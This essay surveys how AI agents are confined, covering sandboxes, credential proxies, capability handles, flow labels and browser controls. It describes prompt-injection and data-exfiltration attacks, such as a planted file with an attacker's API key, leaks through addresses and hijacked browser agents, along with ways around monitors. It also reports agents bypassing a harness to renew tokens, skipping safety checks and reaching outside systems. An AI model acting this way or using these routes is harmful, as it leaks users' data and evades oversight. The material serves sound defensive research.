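The five uncovered routes run through the compiler, a build recipe, the version-control history, a hook and an outside tool server. Each involves a program the agent is allowed to use. Roy classified most routes from documentation and how shells work, and tried only two, so the table shows gaps in the rules but not how often an agent would find them.

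Forbidding more commands didn't solve the problem. Over five weeks, Roy's list grew from 14 rules to 586. It also interfered with ordinary work. Of 64 refused calls in seven weeks, 54 were chains of commands in which only one part had broken a rule.

Roy considers keeping the files under a second account, which would build the program for the agent and return a filtered report. The agent couldn't read the files directly, but a compiler's error message quotes the faulty line and so can reveal part of a file. If the filter removes such messages, the agent can't use them to correct its code. Roy now has to decide how much of the files' contents to release, which is a question of declassification rather than of who may open a file.

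Types don't avoid the problem either, since TACIT's compiler can't check the outside programs that a snippet starts. For those, the remaining protection is the operating-system sandbox. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) states what a sandbox of this kind should guarantee. Let P be a process and everything it starts, W the writable directory and R a set of read-only paths. Then

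writes(P) ⊆ W,  reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R,  net(P) = ∅

where the last condition means no network access. The kernel enforces the file limits with Landlock, whatever language the programs use and however many others they start. This is a real guarantee, but it's much coarser than a capability for each object. Every program in the sandbox gets the same W and R. If CapScope's test runner and patcher need different rights, each needs its own sandbox. The limits also say nothing about programs outside P that read W later.

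Commey tested ZTAC and simpler set-ups against 74 attacks, assuming that the attacker already controlled the agent completely. With only a list of allowed tools, 66 succeeded. Adding a sandbox around commands reduced this to 56. ZTAC's tighter controls let only 2 succeed, but held another 14 for review. Both successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to a permitted address. When Commey removed the sandbox around the agent's own process but kept the broker, 12 attacks succeeded because the agent could bypass the broker. Eleven of the 74 attacks target identity checks and approvals that the simpler set-ups don't have, which exaggerates ZTAC's advantage.

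ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts. The three that failed were starting one program from another, creating a Python virtual environment, and reading a file of protected settings from Python. It finished only 4 of 7 longer workflows. Many build tools work by starting other programs, so a ban on new processes would be hard to accept in everyday development.

### How current agents are confined

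Claude Code, as Anthropic described it in May 2026, runs commands in a sandbox. By default, commands can read files across the computer, but they can write only in the workspace and can't make network connections. This prevents much of the damage a bad command could do, but commands can still read far more than least authority would allow. A command could print another client's contract, and the text would go to the model. A process outside the sandbox also decides which commands run without the sandbox, so a persuasive injection or a careless approval can remove the protection for a command. Anthropic's documentation also describes stronger options, up to a separate virtual machine with its own kernel.

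Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, so no outside process could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't report the error to the user. Anthropic therefore moved the harness outside and left code execution inside, where the virtual machine still controls access to files and the network.

Microsoft moved the harness of Azure SRE Agent out of the environment where the agent's code runs, to protect the harness from the agent. In an early test with no attacker involved, the agent's GitHub access token expired. The agent read the harness's source code on the same machine, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk. Now each agent's code runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. The harness, its policies and its credentials are outside the microVM,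 which blocks outgoing connections by default.

Individuals can set up something similar. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that leave the agent on the user's Mac and run its commands in a Linux sandbox. Commands in the sandbox can reach outside it only through folders the user shares and a proxy that forwards requests to permitted hosts. For an agent called Pi, the user also switches off the built-in tools, which would otherwise work directly on the Mac. Willison argues mainly that a sandbox doesn't depend on any model's judgement, which matters most for people who use cheaper models that are easier to deceive.

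The security company Kudelski's November comparison, *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), covers four ready-made tools: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. They don't all isolate agents in the same way. Docker Sandboxes are microVMs with their own kernel (Sekaran and Selajev, *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*), while ordinary containers share the host's. NVIDIA describes OpenShell as a set of kernel-enforced rules on files, system calls and network connections. In *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, Geiger (2026) argues for combining OpenShell's control over outgoing data with a container that has stronger isolation from the host's kernel. Sandboxes also have flaws. When TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* tested four sandboxes against six kinds of attack, none blocked everything, though all were better than no sandbox.

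### Credentials the agent can use but not read

A sandboxed agent may still need to push code to GitHub or query a database. If its credentials are in the sandbox, any script or package running there can copy them. Several products and Willison's prototypes therefore keep the credentials outside the sandbox and have a proxy add them to outgoing requests. Khan (2026) had an agent make authenticated calls from a Docker Sandbox for five minutes and found no API key among its environment variables.

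Keeping the key in a proxy outside the sandbox prevents theft but not misuse. If the proxy adds the key to every request for a given host, any program in the sandbox still has ambient authority to use the key just by contacting that host. When several agents share a machine, one might also impersonate another. *Aegis OS* (2026) prevents this by requiring each sandbox to present its own random token to the proxy.

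Azure SRE Agent limits the use of credentials more narrowly. When a tool such as `git` requests a credential, it receives a meaningless handle that works only once. The proxy exchanges the handle for a real credential only if the request comes from the right tool call, goes to the approved destination and performs the approved operation, so a handle for pushing to one repository can't be used for another. The handle is much like a sealed box that only the proxy can open. Microsoft's documentation describes a separate service that gives each tool process a short-lived token, which would be weaker if a hostile tool could use that token directly.

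Keeping credentials outside doesn't protect secrets that turn up in ordinary files. During one investigation, Azure SRE Agent found a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model receives a tool's output. Handles also don't ensure that a permitted action is the right one. The agent once shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of five required safety checks. As of August 2026, Microsoft required a person to approve every change and blocked all deletions.

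### Capability designs and coarser walls

Most of these controls limit a whole environment. Programs inside it still refer to files and hosts by name, and each program can access everything the limits allow.

| Control | Examples | How close it is to a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Folder that the user selects | Cowork, Willison's prototypes | Close: selecting the folder also grants it, but the grant covers everything inside |
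| File rules for a process and everything it starts | Claude Code's sandbox, OpenShell | A wall: programs inside can open any permitted path by name |
| Virtual machine | Cowork, Docker Sandboxes, Azure SRE Agent | A wall, with a separate kernel |
| Proxy with a list of hosts | Willison's prototypes, OpenShell | A wall: every program inside can contact every listed host |
| Proxy that adds a key for each host | Docker Sandboxes, Willison's prototypes | A wall: the key is hidden, but contacting the host is enough to use it |
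| Handle for one request | Azure SRE Agent | Closest: it is narrow and expires, though the tool still names the destination separately |

A coarse wall can still be the right choice, because unmodified compilers and test suites run behind it. A developer can also combine the two designs, for example by using narrow handles for email and payments and a sandbox with no network for the build. The guarantees then depend on which kind of access the agent has:

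| Property | Handles to chosen files only | Writable directory | Shell in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't gain authority beyond the grant | Holds | Holds only if the grant counts everything that later readers of the files can do | As for a directory, and the grant must also count everything the sandbox allows |
| Naming a file gives no access to it | Holds | Holds outside the directory, if lookups can't escape it | Fails for every path the sandbox exposes |
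| A reviewer can ignore the agent's code | Holds | Holds for direct access, but she must examine the programs that read the files | Holds for effects inside the sandbox, if she trusts the sandbox |
| Sub-agents can have different rights | Holds | Holds with separate directories | Holds only with separate sandboxes |
| Revocation ends the agent's influence | Holds for new actions; text already written remains | Fails if another program later runs a file the agent left | Fails for the same reason, and running processes must stop too |
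| Data leaves only through channels the user granted | Holds, apart from covert channels | Holds only if the programs that read the directory are confined too | As for a directory, and the sandbox must also block the network |
| The agent can't copy credentials | Holds if the tools keep them private | Holds if the directory contains none | Holds if they stay outside and no readable file contains them |

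## Which guarantees survive when the agent can reach the open web?

A sandbox with no network keeps data in, but many tasks need the web. Suppose the lawyer wants her summary to mention whether the notice period in the lease is still lawful. The agent has to look up the current legislation, so the launcher gives it one more tool:

```
fetch(url):  return the page at that address
```

Each time this tool reads a page, it also sends the page's full address to a server. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, websites commonly log these addresses, and an address can contain any text. The annex could contain an instruction to consult a "reference page" on the drafter's website and to include the client's name and the rent in the address. The page can be blank, because the drafter only has to read the log. The lawyer may see nothing unusual, since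 an agent can make such a request in the background while it loads an image or previews a link.

Web searches also send data out. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker may be able to observe the effects of a public web search, for example through a site's visitor statistics.

### One reference that leads everywhere

The non-amplification proof still limits the agent to the authority it was granted, since the launcher added only one arrow to the reference graph, from the agent's tools to `fetch`. But `fetch` can reach every public web server, so that authority now includes whatever any of those servers will do in response to a request.

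Open web access weakens confinement more. The lawyer gave the agent `fetch` so that it could read, but `fetch` also lets it send data to anyone who runs a server, even if one could argue that the data still leaves only through a channel she granted.

| Property | Handles to chosen files only | The same handles plus `fetch` |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't gain authority beyond the grant | Holds | Holds, but the grant includes every public server |
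| Naming a resource gives no access to it | Holds | Fails for web pages, because an address is enough |
| Data leaves only through channels the user granted | Holds, apart from covert channels | Holds in name only, because the granted channel leads to everyone |
| Revocation ends the agent's influence | Holds for new actions | Stops new requests but can't erase a server's log |
| The agent can't copy credentials | Holds if the tools keep them private | Holds on the same condition |

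### Why a list of approved sites isn't enough

OpenAI gives two reasons why restricting `fetch` to approved sites is not enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at an approved site can end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces so many warnings that users learn to click through them.

An approved site may also host other people's accounts. Anthropic describes an attack on Cowork, which must contact Anthropic's servers to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to `api.anthropic.com`, an approved address. Anthropic now thinks of an approved domain as a capability grant that covers every function the domain offers.

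In this attack, Claude used authority that the attacker had supplied, whereas the compiler in Hardy's story misused its own. A web key, like a capability in Amoeba, is plain text, so a file can carry one into the sandbox without adding an arrow to the reference graph. An analyst therefore has to assume that the agent can use any key an attacker might send it.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which forwards requests to Anthropic's servers only if they use the session token issued to that machine. The approval now covers one account instead of a whole service. Most sites have no such proxy. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` may let data out, because the filter checks the domain but doesn't inspect the traffic.

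OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site. A separate crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, records addresses that are already public. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if the crawler has seen it. Otherwise it looks for another source or warns the user. The page with the legislation would pass, but an address containing the client's name almost certainly wouldn't. Chrome's agent applies a similar rule to addresses its model writes (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

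Some information can still leak through the agent's choice of public pages to request. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests refusing repeated requests for the same address within a session, which would reduce this leak but not end it. The rule also covers only fetching, so it doesn't help when the agent's task is to post something.

### Why a check that ignores content can't stop the leak

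*DelegateGuard*, the system whose table records a purpose and a data label for each capability, comes with a proof that this kind of table has a limit. Suppose a monitor decides whether to allow an action from the following facts alone:

- who holds the capability, and which grants it came from
- the purpose and the operation
- the labels on the data
- the sink

The monitor in *DelegateGuard* ignores the content and amount of the data. Proposition 1 states that if an active grant authorises a sink that outsiders can observe, the monitor will permit some run in which arbitrary secret content reaches those outsiders.

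The proof takes three steps:

1. Choose a harmless action that the monitor permits through this sink.
2. Replace its content with a secret, and leave the holder, purpose, operation, labels and sink as they were. The monitor receives the same facts, so it makes the same decision.
3. The secret reaches the sink, where an outsider reads it.

The second step keeps the labels the same, which limits the result. The proposition applies when the grant covers the secret's label, or when the agent can declare its own labels, as it can in *DelegateGuard*'s prototype. Accurate labels can still protect the secret, because the monitor will refuse if trusted software labels it correctly and the grant doesn't cover that label.

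A general `fetch` tool meets both conditions on the sink. The grant authorises it, and whoever runs the server can observe the request.

### What the experiments found

*DelegateGuard*'s tests used five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling, summarising a contract, reviewing code and updating customer records. Each had one legitimate sink. The attacker could plant instructions in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message between agents. Testing each workflow with each of these attacks and three arrangements of agents gave 45 attacked runs, each paired with a run without an attack. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that often obeyed the planted instructions.

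With *DelegateGuard*, 9 of the 45 attacked runs leaked, compared with 38 without a monitor, and all 45 ordinary runs finished. The nine leaks all came from the code-review workflow, which leaked in every attacked run. Its legitimate sink was a comment on a public repository, and the grant let the agent use details of an unpublished vulnerability when writing that comment. The other four workflows sent their results to the user or to internal records, and none of them leaked.

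A second experiment used scripted agents, in 450 runs, to compare defences:

| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| List of allowed sinks | 20% | 100% |
| Flow labels, in a simplified form | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor that blocks any message containing the secret | 0% | 20% |
| *DelegateGuard* | 20% | 100% |

On this measure, *DelegateGuard* did no better than a plain list. In ten other tests, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled its task or sent the wrong data to an allowed sink. *DelegateGuard* blocked all ten, while the list and the simplified labels blocked none.

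The output monitor stopped every leak because it checked content, but it also blocked most legitimate work, since a contract summary is supposed to contain confidential material. A better monitor would have to check whether the recipient should receive the text.

How well *DelegateGuard* stopped attacks depended on whether outsiders could see the sink. In three further workflows with public sinks, it let through 36 of 84 attacks, but it let through none when the same tests treated every legitimate sink as internal.

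The results also depend on the initial grant. Adding one outside web address to it for convenience let 30 of the 45 scripted attacks succeed, though the monitor's code hadn't changed. The monitor still blocked the other 15, in which an agent tried to act after its grant had been revoked. Most other mistakes in the grant either made no difference or blocked legitimate work. For example, leaving out the right to transmit stopped all 45 ordinary tasks.

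An agent sometimes has more authority than anyone intended to give it, and a theorem about a grant with no network access doesn't apply to a machine that is connected to the network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into outside companies' systems in 2026 from test environments that Anthropic believed were closed but a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet.

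### Keeping the web reader away from private data

The lawyer's request needs both the lease and the web, but one agent doesn't have to hold both. She could use two:

```
reader:      web access, no lease
             returns months (0 to 60) and in_force (true or false)
summariser:  the lease and those two values, no web access
```

The reader never receives the lease, so it can't leak it. The summariser can't make web requests. A hostile web page can make the reader return the wrong number of months, but it can't pass an instruction to the summariser, because neither value can hold a sentence.

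*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates such a reader when the main agent needs one. Before the reader opens an untrusted page, the main agent fixes the form of the answer, which may contain bounded numbers and choices from a list but no free text. Afterwards the system discards the reader's conversation. The reader starts with a copy of the main agent's conversation and the same restrictions, so that an agent can't escape its restrictions by starting a reader. The lawyer's agent therefore has to start the reader before opening the lease.

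The reverse arrangement, in which a sub-agent reads the lease and answers a web-connected agent in the same form, is riskier. Each answer is one of 122 combinations, so it can carry almost seven bits about the lease, and enough answers could reveal the client's name. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore treat even a short fixed-form answer as a possible leak and allow it only if trusted policy permits it.

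This separation works best when the agent can plan its calls in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. Looking up a section the lawyer has named is data-independent, but finding out which laws apply to this lease is not, because the agent has to read the lease to know what to search for. Its searches will then reveal something about the lease even if nobody attacks the agent. The lawyer has to decide whether she minds revealing to a search engine that someone is asking about notice periods in commercial leases.

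Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, gives the planning model more choice. Like CaMeL, it hides untrusted text in variables, and a second model without tools can extract fixed-form answers from them. The planning model can also read a variable in full, but FIDES then restricts its later calls. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks switched off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent.

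### Labels that follow the data

Flow labels deal with agents that do read both private and untrusted text. In APPA, a label has two parts: R, the set of people who may read the data, and t, a level of trust. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Suppose anyone may read the page of legislation, but only the lawyer and Ana may read the lease. Then only they may read a summary that draws on both. As with CaMeL's labels, this keeps the summary from Ben. It also keeps the summary out of web addresses, because the server's owner isn't allowed to read it. Unlike *DelegateGuard*'s prototype, this arrangement doesn't rely on labels that the agent declares.

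The check has to come before the tool runs. In one test by Kravchenko and colleagues, a single tool call reads a confidential ledger and emails it. A monitor that checks only what the agent has already read allows the call, because none of that data is confidential. APPA computes the label the data will have after the read and blocks the call.

Labels become too strict because nobody can tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and says that, for now, a system must assume that every input influenced the output. Once the lawyer's agent has read the lease, everything it writes counts as confidential, including a search for the date of a public holiday. Labels only get stricter, so the agent can eventually do very little. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues,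 2026) reports that defences of this kind have reduced the number of completed AgentDojo tasks by up to 30%.

They argue that this comparison is unfair to labels, because an agent without them needs a person to approve every important action. Labels show which actions comply with the policy, so a person has to approve only the rest. On AgentDojo, even basic labels reduced approvals by up to a third without lowering the number of tasks completed. Their own agent, Prudentia, knows the policies and plans around them, and it reduced approvals by almost half compared with FIDES. These counts assume that the person would approve every call in a successful run, so they measure how often the system would ask for approval, but not how well the person would judge the requests.

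An agent has to release some data to be useful, which requires declassification. Prudentia omits a general option to declassify private data because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Instead, it asks for approval of the particular call, much as Agent libOS does. Zhang points out that Agent libOS can't control what the recipient does next; no label would prevent Ana from posting the summary online.

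A model can also make the decision. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call compares the proposed output with the protected records and approves it only if the two are unrelated in meaning. Proposition 1 does not apply to this test because the test depends on content. However, the test is only as reliable as the model, and it would reject a client summary because the summary is obviously related to the lease. It suits messages that should contain nothing private, such as web searches.

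APPA offers the agent ways to continue after a refusal, including a one-time approval, a trusted program that removes secrets, or a separate reader. In 1,320 test runs with three models, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks across models and benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Luna on a set of office workflows, the completion rate was 88%, but it fell to 56.5% without separate readers and to 35% without the suggested ways to continue. Most of APPA's usefulness on those tasks therefore comes from its recovery options. The runs repeat only 44 task designs, and the result depends on accurate descriptions of each tool's behaviour.

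### Interfaces for one site

The launcher can also do without a general `fetch`. If the lawyer needs only legislation, it can supply this instead:

```
legislation.section(act, number)    # act comes from a fixed list
```

The tool builds the address itself, from an act on the list and a section number, and contacts one official site. Like `send_to_client`, its destination is built in, so text in the annex can't redirect it. The agent could still encode information in its choice of sections, but the drafter of the lease can't read the official site's logs. The attacker therefore can't observe the sink, so one of the two conditions in Proposition 1 no longer holds.

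Someone has to write an interface for each site, and the agent can't follow a link to a useful page elsewhere. These drawbacks are minor for a law firm that consults the same four databases every day, but they make the agent unsuitable for open-ended research.

### Agents that operate a browser

An agent that clicks and types in the user's own browser has wider ambient authority, because the browser is already logged in to her accounts. The same-origin policy normally prevents one site's pages from reading or changing another's, but it doesn't stop the user, or an agent acting for her, from reading information on one site and typing it into another.

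Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026. In ChatGPT Atlas, a malicious page got the agent to summarise embedded content from a different site and enter the summary into a form that went to the attacker. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents enough access for the same attack to work if an injection succeeded. In these browsers, the same-origin policy was only as strong as the model's resistance to injected instructions. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access, which made them safer but less useful.

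Chrome's planned remedy uses two lists of sites for each task. The agent may read from the first and may click and type only on the second. A separate component chooses the sites without seeing any web content, so a page can't add itself to either list. Parker reports that the first version included only the second list.

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, control actions within a site as well. A rule about clicks is hard to write, because a click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it. Blocking one route to a page doesn't work either. When they stopped an agent from going directly to a site, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result. But almost any click that changes something on a website makes the browser send a request to the site's server, and the request shows what the action is. CeLLMate therefore checks requests:

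1. The website publishes a list, called an agent sitemap, that matches each kind of request to an action such as "view cart" or "place order".
2. The site or another trusted party writes policies for these actions, for example "allow an order up to a given amount".
3. A language model reads the user's request, but no web pages, and picks the policies that the task needs. The user confirms them.
4. A browser extension blocks any request that the chosen policies don't allow.

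Some limits can be enforced only by keeping track of earlier actions. If each order is checked separately, an agent with a $50 spending limit could place two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders.

Frontier models from 2025 picked exactly the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in each of three categories of website. They were less reliable at filling in details such as a spending limit, getting 81% to 97% right on shopping tasks. To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for sharing code. The scripts tried to steal access tokens, delete projects and add an attacker's login key, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. Pages took 7.25% to 15% longer to load, depending on the length of the sitemap, a small delay compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

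The main drawback is that websites would have to write sitemaps and keep them up to date. Meng and colleagues wrote GitLab's by hand, with 51 entries. An action missing from the sitemap gets no protection beyond what the browser already provides. ceLLMate also doesn't yet check WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

All 12 scripts attempted actions that the task didn't need. The user had asked the agent to comment on a GitLab issue or vote for it, so the policies let the agent write on issues. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate doesn't check a comment's contents or track where the text came from. A hijacked agent could therefore have put a secret in the comment it was supposed to write, where anyone with access to the issue could read it.
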